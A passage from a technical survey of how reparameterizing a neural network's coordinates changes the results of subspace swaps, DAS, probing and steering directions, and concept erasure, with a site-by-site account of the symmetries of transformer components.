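The theorem takes the low-level model and its blocks as given. A change of coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks exactly when it applies a separate invertible map within each block and then permutes the coordinates. The within-block maps can be non-linear. The permutation can interleave the blocks, for example by moving {1, 2} and {3, 4} to positions {1, 3} and {2, 4}, as long as the researcher tracks where each coordinate went.

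One direction of the proof is routine. To compute a concept from its new coordinates, we undo the permutation and then the within-block map, and apply the old function. Setting an old block to a fixed value corresponds to setting its new group of coordinates to another fixed value. For the other direction, Zaghw and colleagues use a high-level model whose concepts are the full values of the blocks. If the map preserves this abstraction, each old block is a function of one group of new coordinates. Two different values of that group cannot give the same old block. Otherwise we could fill in the remaining coordinates identically and get two new vectors that decode to the same old vector, which is impossible for an invertible map. So each old block and its new group determine each other, and the map acts on every block separately.

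The same class of maps appears in research on what a learning method can recover from data. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes a setting in which a method can identify groups of causal variables but not the variables inside each group. The method leaves undetermined the order of the groups and an invertible map within each one. By the theorem, this ambiguity does not change the results of interventions on whole groups. It may change the results of an intervention on part of a group, because the unknown map may mix that part with the rest of the group.

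### A broken abstraction and a surviving one

Zaghw and colleagues use the two-bit map from the previous section, which replaces (x₁, x₂) with (x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₂), as an example of failure. The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are equal. This map turns a fixed setting into a copying operation. It also leaves the two concepts without separate groups of variables, because recovering x₁ requires both new bits and recovering x₂ requires the second one.

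Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Copying the source's first bit into the base should give (1, 1). In the new coordinates, the base is (1, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Their first bits match, so copying the first bit changes nothing, and the result decodes to (0, 1) instead of (1, 1).

This example also shows how the theorem differs from the result for subspaces. XOR is addition modulo 2, so the two-bit map is linear in that arithmetic, and APA⁻¹ gives a projector that reproduces the intended swap. The projector extracts the XOR of the two new bits, which is the old x₁. But the map violates the requirement that each concept belong to its own group of coordinates. Zaghw and colleagues allow a block to move to other coordinates, but not to a subspace that isn't aligned with the coordinates. Subspace swaps allow both, so for them we can replace the permutation in the theorem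 with any invertible linear map.

Their second example has four bits in two blocks, {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}. The first concept is whether the bits in the first block differ, and the second is whether the bits in the second block differ. The map

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁ ⊕ x₃, x₂ ⊕ x₃, x₃, x₄)

mixes the blocks, since it adds x₃ to both bits of the first one. However, adding the same bit to both never changes whether they differ.

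If the base is 0010 and the source is 1000, swapping the first block gives 1010, in which the two bits within each block differ. In the new coordinates, the base is 1110 and the source is still 1000, so the swap again gives 1010. This decodes to 0110 rather than 1010, but the two bits within each block still differ. A network whose later part uses only the two concepts would give the same output for both vectors.

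So a map outside the class must break some abstraction, but it needn't break the one the researcher cares about. The same is true of maps that fail the product-map condition, because that condition requires the whole decoded vector to be right. If the later part of the running example output only x, the map (x, y + x²) would preserve the result of swapping x, since (3, −6) and (3, 2) have the same x. A result that survives a particular change of coordinates therefore doesn't show that the change kept the subspace and its complement apart.

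### An experiment with separately trained autoencoders

Zaghw and colleagues also tested whether an edit to one block can be transferred between separately trained networks. They generated lists of ten numbers from four hidden quantities, s₁, u₁, s₂ and u₂. Each list was the sum of two non-linear functions, one of s₁ and u₁ and the other of s₂ and u₂. They trained autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the input from it. The short list had two blocks of two numbers, each with its own decoder, and the reconstruction was the sum of the two decoders' outputs.

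They trained one reference autoencoder and ten possible recipients, and kept those whose reconstruction error was at most 1% of the data's variance. The reference and four recipients passed. The other six had errors of about 10%.

The concepts were s₁ and s₂. The researchers fitted an affine map to read s₁ from the corresponding block of the reference network. To set s₁ to a chosen value, they made the smallest change to the block that caused the map to output that value. They then translated the edited block into a recipient network's coordinates with a second affine map, fitted on observations encoded by both networks. The recipient decoded the translated block together with its own other block. Because the researchers knew how the data were generated, they could compare this output with the correct observation, in which s₁ had changed and the other three quantities had not.

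Across 5,000 edits for each concept, the error was about 0.007 in the reference network and 0.009 to 0.012 in the four recipients. Most of the recipients' error came from imperfect reconstruction, since it was about 0.008 before any edit. The transfer added 0.002 to 0.004.

This supports the theorem's practical use only under favourable conditions. The autoencoders had the same additive structure as the data, and the researchers used the known values of s₁ and s₂ to fit the maps that read out the concepts. Both these maps and the maps between networks were affine, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's more surprising claim that maps within a block can be non-linear. Zaghw and colleagues describe the experiment as an approximate illustration and leave real neural representations to future work. The theorem also assumes deterministic models, an exact abstraction and blocks that are already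 known, but finding the blocks is usually the main difficulty in a trained transformer.

The table lists the largest class of invertible maps that meets each requirement, with examples that use the running example's two coordinates. For subspace swaps, we assume that the map and its inverse are continuous and that the space has at least two dimensions.

| What has to survive | Largest class of maps | A map that qualifies | A map that does not |
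|---|---|---|---|
| The whole-vector swap | All invertible maps | (x, y + x²) | None among invertible maps |
| One subspace swap, with the same subspace and complement afterwards | Product maps | (x³, y) | (x, y + x²) |
| One subspace swap, with a new subspace and complement allowed | Product maps followed by an invertible linear map | (x³ + y, x³ − y) | (x, y + x²) |
| Every constructive abstraction on fixed blocks of coordinates | Invertible maps within blocks, followed by a permutation of coordinates | (y, x³) | (x + y, y) |
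| Every subspace swap, with each complement carried along | Affine maps | (2x + y + 1, x + y) | (x³, y) |

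## Is it enough that the map carries the subspace along?

A linear map can send the swapped subspace to itself and still change the result of the swap, because it may tilt the complement. For example, the shear φ(x, y) = (x + y, y) tilts the y-axis but leaves every point of the x-axis where it was. An experimenter who swapped the x-axis in the original network would therefore naturally swap it again after the shear.

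In the running example, the base (1, 2) becomes (3, 2) and the source (3, 5) becomes (8, 5). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (8, 2). The later part of the network decodes this by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which gives (6, 2). In the original network, swapping x gave (3, 2).

Suppose the later part contains a neuron that fires when x exceeds 4. The neuron doesn't fire after the original swap, where x is 3, but it does after the swap in the sheared coordinates, where x is 6. The two networks give the same output for every input, yet the same experiment on "the x-axis" gives different results.

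The copied coordinate is the source's x plus the source's y, but decoding subtracts the base's y. The decoded x is wrong by the difference between the two y-values, here 5 − 2 = 3. The error is zero when source and base have the same y, so an experiment on pairs that differ only in x would not detect it. Suppose x and y are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and the network outputs whether x exceeds 0.5. In the original coordinates, swapping x has an IIA of 1.00. In the sheared coordinates, swapping the first coordinate still has an IIA of 1.00 on pairs with matching y, but only 0.75 on random pairs.

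### Carrying the complement as well

The previous section showed that the projector APA⁻¹ reproduces the original swap after a linear map A. For the shear, this matrix has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0), so it sends (x, y) to (x − y, 0). After the shear, the source and base differ by (5, 3), which the projector sends to (2, 0). Adding this to the base gives (5, 2), which decodes to (3, 2), the right answer.

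The image of the new projector is still the x-axis, but its kernel is the diagonal y = x, because the shear sends (0, 1) to (1, 1). Signal processing has long used oblique projectors for a similar problem. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) traces them to research on separating a signal from interference when the two occupy subspaces that aren't perpendicular. In the sheared coordinates, y interferes with x in this way.

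Specifying a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes k(d − k) numbers, and specifying its complement takes another k(d − k). For a single direction in BERT-base, that is 767 numbers for the direction and 767 for the complement. Rotation-based DAS learns only the subspace, which determines the complement because the two must be perpendicular. The implementation that Mueller and colleagues used for their benchmark trains just the k perpendicular vectors that span the subspace.

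Work on concept erasure suggests that this choice can matter a lot in language models. Erasure subtracts a component from each activation vector, instead of replacing it, so that no linear classifier can detect some concept afterwards. *LEACE* (2023) proves that the subtraction succeeds exactly when it removes all differences between the average activation vectors of the concept's classes. This condition determines the subspace to remove but leaves its complement free. LEACE chooses the complement that changes the activations least on average, which is usually oblique, whereas an older method, SAL, uses the orthogonal complement.

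The paper compared LEACE and SAL by erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of several models. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Erasing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69. A researcher using only SAL would have concluded that the model depends on part of speech far more than the LEACE result indicates. The choice of complement may not explain the whole difference, because SAL also lacks a constant term that LEACE uses to keep the average activation unchanged.

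### When a right angle stays a right angle

Rotation-based DAS uses the subspace's orthogonal complement in whichever coordinates it runs. We can therefore ask which linear maps A turn one orthogonal swap into another.

Let U be the swapped subspace, u any vector in U, and v any vector perpendicular to U. The carried projector is orthogonal when Au and Av are perpendicular for every such u and v. Their dot product is

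(Au)·(Av) = (AᵀAu)·v,

where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. The right-hand side is zero for every v perpendicular to U exactly when AᵀAu lies in U. So the condition is that AᵀA maps U into itself.

For the shear, AᵀA has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). It sends (1, 0) to (1, 1), which is off the x-axis, so the condition fails. For the map that doubles x, AᵀA has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1) and maps the x-axis to itself, which is why the plain swap of x worked after doubling in the first section. But doubling x would change the result of an orthogonal swap along the diagonal, because AᵀA sends (1, 1) to (4, 1), which is off the diagonal.

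Every linear map meets the condition for some subspaces. AᵀA is symmetric, so it has d perpendicular directions that it only stretches, and any subspace spanned by some of them meets the condition. For the shear, those directions are roughly (1, 1.618) and (1, −0.618). The shear sends them to (2.618, 1.618) and (0.382, −0.618), which are still perpendicular. All other lines in the plane fail the condition. There is no reason to expect a direction that DAS finds by training to be one of these two.

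Suppose A preserves orthogonal swaps of every subspace. Then AᵀA sends each line through the origin to itself. If AᵀA multiplies u by a and an independent vector v by b, it sends u + v to au + bv. This has to be a multiple of u + v, so a = b. AᵀA therefore multiplies every vector by the same number c, which is positive because it is the square of the factor by which A stretches lengths. Dividing A by √c gives a map that preserves lengths, so A is a rotation or reflection multiplied by a scale factor.

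Shifts again cancel out, so the maps that preserve every orthogonal swap are the similarities. The earlier argument about flats still rules out non-linear maps, because it only required that any subspace can be the image of a projector, and this is true of orthogonal projectors. Fixing the number of dimensions k, as DAS usually does, doesn't allow any more linear maps when k is less than d, because each line is the intersection of the k-dimensional subspaces that contain it.

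*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) uses this class of maps to swap components between two networks. It trains one matrix for each network, a rotation times a learned scale. The scale cancels when the swap is within one network, but a swap between two networks multiplies the copied component by the ratio of their scales. Grant tested the method on small networks that had learned to count tokens and repeat the count. IIA exceeded 0.99 between the input embeddings of different architectures. In comparisons with networks that used a single token type for both counting and responding, it was 0.555.

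The high scores show that similarities were sufficient for those pairs. A low score is harder to interpret, because similarities may fail to match corresponding components of two networks that differ only by a shear, even though the networks compute the same function.

### Can a new rotation repair the swap?

An experimenter could run DAS again in the sheared coordinates to find a different subspace. To reproduce the original swap for every base and source, the new projector Q would have to act like APA⁻¹ on every difference between two vectors, so it would have to equal APA⁻¹. But Q is orthogonal because DAS uses a rotation, and *Nonlinear non-extensive approach for identification of structured information* (2009) states that a projector is orthogonal exactly when it is self-adjoint, which for a real matrix means symmetric. APA⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0), so it isn't symmetric. If the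 later part of the network gives different outputs for different activation vectors, no rotation-based swap in the sheared coordinates can reproduce the original swap's outputs for every base and source.

A rotation may still succeed if the later part of the network ignores some differences. The orthogonal projector whose kernel is the diagonal sends (x, y) to half of (x − y, y − x), so the difference (5, 3) becomes (1, −1). The swap gives (4, 1), which decodes to (3, 1). This result has the source's x, but y has fallen from 2 to 1. The neuron that fires when x exceeds 4 still responds correctly to this swap on every pair, but a network that adds x and y outputs 4 instead of 5.

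| Swap in the sheared coordinates | Direction of the change | Old quantity taken from the source | Decoded result | Neuron for x above 4 | Output x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | x + y | (6, 2) | Fires | 8 |
| Orthogonal projector with the diagonal as kernel | (1, −1) | x | (3, 1) | Silent | 4 |
| Carried projector, APA⁻¹ | (1, 0) | x | (3, 2) | Silent | 5 |

A DAS search scored only on that neuron could therefore reach a perfect IIA and return the line through (1, −1). In the original coordinates, this is the line through (2, −1), not the x-axis. The search would have found a correct way to read x, but intervening along this line would also change y.

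### Reading and writing directions

When the swapped subspace is a line, the projector is P = uwᵀ, where u is the writing direction, w is the reading direction, and w·u = 1. The shear leaves u at (1, 0) but changes w from (1, 0) to (1, −1), which is at 45 degrees to u. Checking that the map carries the subspace along tests only u, so it doesn't detect the change in w.

The kernel of P consists of all vectors perpendicular to w. If P is an orthogonal projector, u is also perpendicular to that kernel, so u and w are parallel. Rotation-based DAS therefore has to use the same direction for u and w.

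The same separation exists in more dimensions. *Projection methods and discrete gradient methods for preserving first integrals of ODEs* (2013), a paper on solving differential equations numerically, describes an oblique projector by one basis for its image and another for the space perpendicular to its kernel. If these bases are the columns of U and W, the projector is U(WᵀU)⁻¹Wᵀ. The columns of U are the writing directions, and those of W are the reading directions.

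Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting reading directions into writing directions is consistent under all invertible linear maps, except the trivial rule that always returns zero. Once we choose an inner product, a rule exists, but it stays consistent only under similarities if we care about direction alone, and only under isometries if length matters too. Yao and colleagues point out that researchers nevertheless compare the weights of linear classifiers with steering vectors, or add those weights to activations, because all of these are lists of d numbers.

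In a recent experiment, the best directions for probing (detecting a concept from an activation vector) differed from the best directions for steering (adding a direction to the vector to change the model's behaviour). Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They tested a range of directions for both uses, starting with the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Directions further along the range increasingly discounted dimensions in which activations vary widely within a class. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the steering strength so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

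In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing was. This doesn't directly measure w and u for a swap, because steering adds a fixed vector without using a source, and the best probe depends on how the sample of texts varies as well as on what the later layers read. But it makes it doubtful that a single direction will usually be best for both reading and writing.

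Sadeghi and Becker also used fitted linear maps to transfer directions between models, with one rule for steering directions and another for probes. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. The difference-of-averages direction kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance. The two rules would be the same for an orthogonal map, because the inverse transpose of an orthogonal matrix is the matrix itself.

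A search could learn u and w separately, at the cost of a wider class of maps that can also find spurious features.

### The complement depends on an inner product

An inner product assigns a number to each pair of vectors, and these numbers define lengths and angles. It has the form aᵀMb, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. The ordinary dot product has M = I. Two vectors are perpendicular when their inner product is zero, so changing M can change which vectors are perpendicular.

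Every projector is orthogonal under some inner product. We take a basis of its image and a basis of its kernel, write them together as the columns of a matrix B, and set M = (BBᵀ)⁻¹. This amounts to expressing both vectors in the combined basis and then taking the ordinary dot product. For the carried projector in the sheared coordinates, the columns of B are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the inner product of a and b is

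(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂) + a₂b₂.

Under this rule, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are perpendicular. The rule is the original network's dot product, because a₁ − a₂ and a₂ are the decoded coordinates of a. An experimenter who used it could still take the complement "at right angles" and get the right answer.

Choosing a complement therefore amounts to choosing an inner product. Two inner products can give one subspace the same orthogonal complement and give others different ones, as the dot products before and after doubling x do. If they give every subspace the same orthogonal complement, one is a multiple of the other, by the same argument that led to similarities.

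The function a network computes does not determine the geometry of its activations. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* demonstrates this by reparameterizing two small trained image classifiers with invertible linear maps. All predictions stayed the same, but in a classifier of handwritten digits, the cosine similarity between two activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average, and about two of a vector's ten nearest neighbours were replaced.

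Several researchers have proposed inner products to replace the dot product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses the inverse covariance of the vectors a model assigns to its output words, so that concepts which can vary independently should be perpendicular. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that later work weakened the evidence for this, because even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions.

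In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead define an inner product on the hidden activations. They report that the typical angle between activation vectors drifts away from 90 degrees under the dot product but returns to 90 degrees under their inner product. Yao and colleagues cite an argument that also bears on this result: rescaling a space to even out its variation can itself produce right angles, whether or not the network has learned that structure.

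LEACE also takes its geometry from data, because its projector is orthogonal under the inverse covariance of the activations. When A changes the coordinates, the covariance changes with them, so A maps the old complement to the new one. For a concept with two classes, the projector writes along the difference between the class means and reads along a direction that gives less weight to high-variance dimensions, much like the two ends of Sadeghi and Becker's range.

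But a complement can transform correctly with the coordinates and still be the wrong complement. Suppose that x and y in the running example have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 across the network's inputs. The inverse covariance then makes the x-axis perpendicular to the line through (0.5, 1), so the swap transfers the value of x − y/2 instead of x. The base (1, 2) becomes (1.5, 2) instead of (3, 2). Carrying this projector along gives the same wrong answer in any linear coordinates.

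## Which reparameterizations do transformers admit?

A trained transformer can absorb different changes of coordinates into its weights at different sites. On the residual stream, these are nearly all rotations, which preserve right angles, so a rotation-based swap gives the same result afterwards. Inside an attention head, they include stretches and shears, which can change the result. Yao and colleagues require a claim about the network's function to hold under at least the changes of coordinates available at the site.

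The maps at every site below are affine, so a general linear swap, which specifies its complement separately, gives the same result when its projector is transformed along with the coordinates. Rotation-based swaps need to be checked site by site.

### The residual stream

Each layer normalizes its input from the residual stream. Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and many other open models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. Rotating the vector doesn't change its root mean square, so the gains are the only part of RMSNorm that may not commute with a rotation. We can fold them into the weight matrices that follow and set them to 1.

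Let Q be any rotation or reflection of the d-dimensional space. A matrix W that writes to the stream, such as the embedding or a layer's output matrix, becomes QW, and a matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WQ⁻¹. Any bias b that a layer adds to the stream becomes Qb. The stream then holds Qh instead of h, and every layer computes the same queries, keys, values and feed-forward activations as before. All layers must use the same Q, because the skip connection has no weights that could convert one Q into another. All tokens must also share Q, because the same weights process every token.

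We can also multiply everything written to the stream by the same positive number, because the normalizers divide it out, apart from the effect of a tiny constant they use to avoid division by zero. (This doesn't extend to Mazaheri's depth-dependent rescaling, which changes the architecture.) Stretching some directions more than others isn't admissible. It changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, so the normalizer would divide each vector by its own factor, and no fixed matrix can undo that. The admissible maps are therefore similarities without a shift, and these preserve every orthogonal swap.

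Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, derives a much smaller group for the same kind of model. It contains only the signed permutations, which reorder coordinates and can flip their signs. The answers differ because Sweeney leaves the gains in place and requires the normalizer's output to change in the same way as its input. For example, if we ignore the division, a normalizer with gains 2 and 1 turns (3, 4) into (6, 4). A quarter turn sends (3, 4) to (−4, 3), so the output should become (−4, 6), but the gains produce (−8, 3). Swapping the two coordinates together with their gains works, since (4, 3) becomes (4, 6), which is the original output with its coordinates swapped.

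If two coordinates had equal gains in every normalizer, we could still rotate them into each other. Sweeney looked for such pairs in five public checkpoints. Single layers had ties involving up to 345 coordinates, but no pair had equal gains in all of a model's normalizers.

The smaller group matters when copying a list of numbered coordinates from one checkpoint to another, since a rotation would spread each coordinate over many others. A subspace swap on the residual stream only requires that later layers can undo the change, so the full group of rotations applies. Folding in the gains requires two separate matrices in a model that normally uses one to embed and score tokens.

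LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing. The mean measures a vector's component along the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1), so a rotation must fix that direction. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) and Karasan both use such rotations. Sweeney proves that if the gains are left in place, only permutations are allowed, optionally combined with flipping every sign at once. In Sweeney's numerical tests on seven architectures, random coordinate changes from the correct group altered the output scores by at most 0.00013. Flipping the signs of GPT-2's coordinates independently, which LayerNorm doesn't allow, produced an error of 105.8.

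LayerNorm allows one exception. If every layer and the final readout subtract the mean first, as in GPT-2, the weights can add any multiple of the all-ones vector to the activations without affecting the output. For example, a map that adds the first coordinate to all the coordinates turns (1, 2, 6) into (2, 3, 7), and subtracting the mean from either vector gives (−2, −1, 3). This map is not a similarity, and it can change the result of a swap. With (1, 2, 6) as the base and (4, 0, 0) as the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (4, 2, 6), or (0, −2, 2) after subtracting the mean. After the map, the base is (2, 3, 7) and the source is (8, 4, 4), so the same swap gives (8, 3, 7), or (2, −3, 1) after subtracting the mean. Subtracting the mean from both vectors before the swap makes the two results the same.

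### Queries and keys

An attention head multiplies each token's normalized activation vector by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score, and the scores determine how much of each token's value the head passes on. If we multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix Λ and the key matrix by Λ⁻ᵀ, the inverse transpose of Λ, the scores stay the same. For instance, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have a score of 5. Doubling the query's first coordinate and halving the key's gives (2, 2) and (1.5, 1), whose score is also 5.

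*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem about attention layers whose matrices all have full rank and in which no two heads have the same product of query and key matrices. These conditions hold for almost all weights. Any other weights that compute the same attention function differ from the originals only by these maps on queries and keys, by similar maps on values, and by the order of the heads.

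Several papers give other groups because they count different transformations. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, list only rotations and reflections for queries and keys because they multiply both by the same matrix, which preserves every dot product only if it is a rotation or reflection. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) also covers only rotations and reflections.

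Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, allow all invertible maps within heads and find over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. But their group for a whole model only combines the groups of its layers and leaves out the shared rotation of the residual stream, which changes every layer's output. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* includes both the maps within heads, which can differ between layers, and the rotation of the stream, which must be the same in every layer.

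Rotary position encoding, which Llama and Qwen models use, shrinks the group of reparameterizations allowed for queries and keys. It divides a head's coordinates into pairs, each defining a plane. Before the dot product, it rotates each query and key in every plane by an angle proportional to its token's position, at a different rate for each plane. For a query q and a key k that are τ positions apart, the score is qᵀR(τ)k, where R(τ) rotates each plane by an angle proportional to τ.

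Suppose we multiply queries by Λ and keys by Λ′. To preserve every score, we need

ΛᵀR(τ)Λ′ = R(τ) for every τ.

At τ = 0 there is no rotation, so Λ′ = Λ⁻ᵀ as before. Substituting this into the other equations shows that Λ′ must commute with every R(τ), meaning that applying the two in either order must give the same result. Because the planes turn at different rates, Λ′ can't mix them. Within a plane, the only invertible matrices that commute with the rotations are rotations times a scale factor. Stretching one axis fails, for example, because a quarter turn would move the stretch to the other axis.

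Tran and colleagues prove that rotary attention allows only independent rotations and scalings of each rotary plane in its queries and keys. A head with 64 coordinates has 32 planes, each with one angle and one scale factor, so there are 64 free numbers instead of the 64² = 4,096 in an arbitrary invertible matrix. Sinusoidal position encoding, an older method that adds position information to the input, still allows any invertible matrix.

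*GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on storing language models at lower precision, finds only the unscaled rotations of each plane because it considers no other maps. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) includes the scale factors and also covers grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head. These query heads must share one map, so the number of free parameters depends on the number of groups, not heads.

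The scale factors can change the result of a rotation-based swap. Let the running example's vectors, (1, 2) and (3, 5), be keys whose two coordinates belong to different rotary planes, and let the query be (1, 1) at the same position. The base scores 3 and the source scores 8. An orthogonal swap along the diagonal gives the key (3.5, 4.5), which scores 8. Doubling the first plane in the keys and halving it in the queries changes the base to (2, 2), the source to (6, 5) and the query to (0.5, 1), but the scores are still 3 and 8. The diagonal becomes the line through (2, 1), and an orthogonal swap along that line gives (6.4, 4.2), which scores 7.4 instead of 8.

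Some rotation-based swaps still give the same results under these reparameterizations. In the previous section's condition, AᵀA multiplies each plane by the square of its scale factor, so it maps any subspace within one plane to itself, as well as any combination of such subspaces from different planes. A direction with components in two planes fails the condition if the planes' scale factors differ. Without rotary encoding, even a direction within one plane can fail, because Λ can be a shear.

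Yao and colleagues find the same dependence in KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the angles between them. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can lead it to discard different tokens. As an alternative, they measure the distance between two keys by the average squared change in score when one replaces the other:

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂), where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries.

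When the coordinates change, Ω changes with them and the distance stays the same. If the queries span the whole space, Ω could also serve as the inner product for choosing a complement at a key site.

### Values and outputs

A head takes a weighted average of the tokens' values and multiplies it by an output matrix W. Multiplying every value by an invertible matrix M also multiplies the average by M, so replacing W with WM⁻¹ restores the result. Rotary encoding doesn't act on values, so M can be any invertible matrix. With grouped-query attention, the output matrices of all query heads that share a value head must be multiplied by the same M⁻¹.

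If the model has biases, the value vectors can also be shifted without changing the attention layer's output. The attention weights sum to 1, so adding a fixed vector to every value adds that vector once to the weighted average, and the output bias can subtract its effect.

The shear (x + y, y), which changed the result of swapping x in the previous section, is therefore admissible at a value site. It can change the result of a rotation-based swap of part of a value vector. Admissible maps don't change the result of swapping a head's entire output, because each head has its own block of coordinates and these maps never mix the blocks.

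### Feed-forward units

A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, or unit, and multiplies the units by a second matrix. We can reorder the units without changing the layer's output if we reorder the rows of the first matrix and the columns of the second in the same way. With ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, we can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by that number. GELU, a smooth function, doesn't scale in this way, so in general we can only reorder its units. Many current models use gated units, which multiply a non-linear function of the input by a linear one. We can multiply the linear factor by any non-zero number if we divide the unit's outgoing weights by the same number.

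A rotation of the units would generally have to come after the non-linear function. *GaugeQuant* can absorb the inverse rotation into the second matrix but not the rotation itself into the first, so the network would need an extra computation.

Swapping single units or sets of units gives the same result under all these changes. A rotation-based swap along a direction that combines several units gives the same result after reordering, but the result can change if the units are scaled by different factors. Such a swap is therefore unaffected in a GELU layer, but in a ReLU or gated layer its result can depend on the arbitrary scaling of the weights.

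### The final readout

At the end of the network, a readout matrix turns the last activation vector into a score for each possible next token. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two networks give every token the same score on every input, one invertible linear map takes the first network's final vectors to the second's, even if their earlier layers work differently. The theorem assumes that both networks have final activation vectors of length d and readout matrices of rank d, and that the first network's final vectors span the whole space.

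The proof uses d tokens whose rows in the first readout matrix are linearly independent. These rows form an invertible matrix L, and under the assumptions, the same tokens' rows in the second readout matrix form an invertible matrix L*. Since the scores agree, L*h* = Lh for every input, where h and h* are the final vectors of the two networks. So h* = (L*)⁻¹Lh, and the matrix (L*)⁻¹L is the same for all inputs.

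Language models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives the same result if every score rises by the same amount. Lee and Kondor show that, under slightly stronger assumptions, equal probabilities still imply a linear relation between the final vectors. If the readout has a bias for each token, the final vectors can also differ by a shift, so the relation is affine. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version. If the average squared difference between the two score vectors is at most ε², a linear map matches the final vectors with an average squared error of at most ε²/σ². Here σ is the smallest factor by which the second readout matrix stretches any vector, so the guarantee is weak when σ is small.

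A standard transformer can't realize every affine map of the vector that its readout matrix multiplies, because a normalizer produces that vector. But it can rescale each coordinate separately by changing the normalizer's gains and adjusting the readout matrix to compensate. This changes the results of some rotation-based swaps. The same rescaling is possible after the normalizers in earlier layers, so it's safer to run a rotation-based swap on the residual stream before a normalizer than on the normalizer's output.

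For each site, the table lists the maps that apply and what happens to a rotation-based swap when the experimenter transforms the subspace into the new coordinates but takes the perpendicular complement there.

| Site | Changes of coordinates | Rotation-based swap |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains folded in | One rotation or reflection and one overall scale, shared by all layers | Survives |
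| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains in place and moving with the coordinates | Signed permutations and one overall scale | Survives |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm, gains folded in | Similarities that keep the all-ones direction, plus arbitrary additions along it | Survives if the experimenter first subtracts the mean |
| Queries and keys without rotary encoding | Any invertible linear map on one, with its inverse transpose on the other | Can change |
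| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | A separately scaled rotation of each rotary plane | Survives if the subspace splits into parts within single planes |
| Values and head outputs | Any invertible linear map within a head, and shifts if there are biases | Can change, unless it swaps whole heads |
| Feed-forward units with GELU | Reordering | Survives |
| Feed-forward units with ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling | Survives for sets of units, but can change for other directions |
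| Final readout, across networks with equal scores | Affine maps | Can change |

### Testing a measurement by rotating the stream

These groups can also be used to test a measurement by repeating it after reparameterizing the network. Karasan did this for parallel analysis, the method of counting dimensions described in the first section. The experiment applied five random transformations to the residual stream of each of five models, four with RMSNorm and one with LayerNorm. On ten test prompts, every transformed model generated the same tokens as the original, and its log-probabilities for fixed answers changed by less than 0.0001.

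The 1,141 changed counts out of 1,200 come from the four RMSNorm models, with one rotation per model and activations that Karasan centered but did not standardize. The random shuffling explains little of this, since rerunning the main version of the method with a new random seed and no rotation changed only 74 of 1,200 counts.

Most changes were small. In the main version, which also standardizes each coordinate, the median change was 2, compared with a median original count of 39. But the changes still mattered in Karasan's application, which uses the count to compute a score and decide whether a text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. With the decision threshold fixed, the transformations reversed a median of 26% of decisions, whereas changing only the random seed reversed none of 1,200.

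Karasan also tested two scores that depend only on inner products between activation vectors. The transformations changed these scores by less than 0.0000001, and the scores separated texts with and without the evidence about as well as the original score did. An orthogonal swap on the residual stream is likewise stable under rotation, because rotation preserves inner products. At a value site, however, a test of a rotation-based swap has to include a stretch or a shear, because rotating the coordinates alone would preserve the right angle between the subspace and its complement.

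## What happens when the search for a subspace may use more maps?

Researchers usually search a class of alignment maps and report the best score, rather than testing one subspace fixed in advance. The published claim therefore tends to have the form "some map in this class gives a high IIA". *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines abstraction in this form. An algorithm is a V-abstraction of a network if at least one alignment map in the class V makes the network's swaps agree with the algorithm on every pair of inputs. Such a claim can still hold after a change of coordinates that alters the original swap, because the search may return a different map in the new coordinates.

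### Closed classes of swaps

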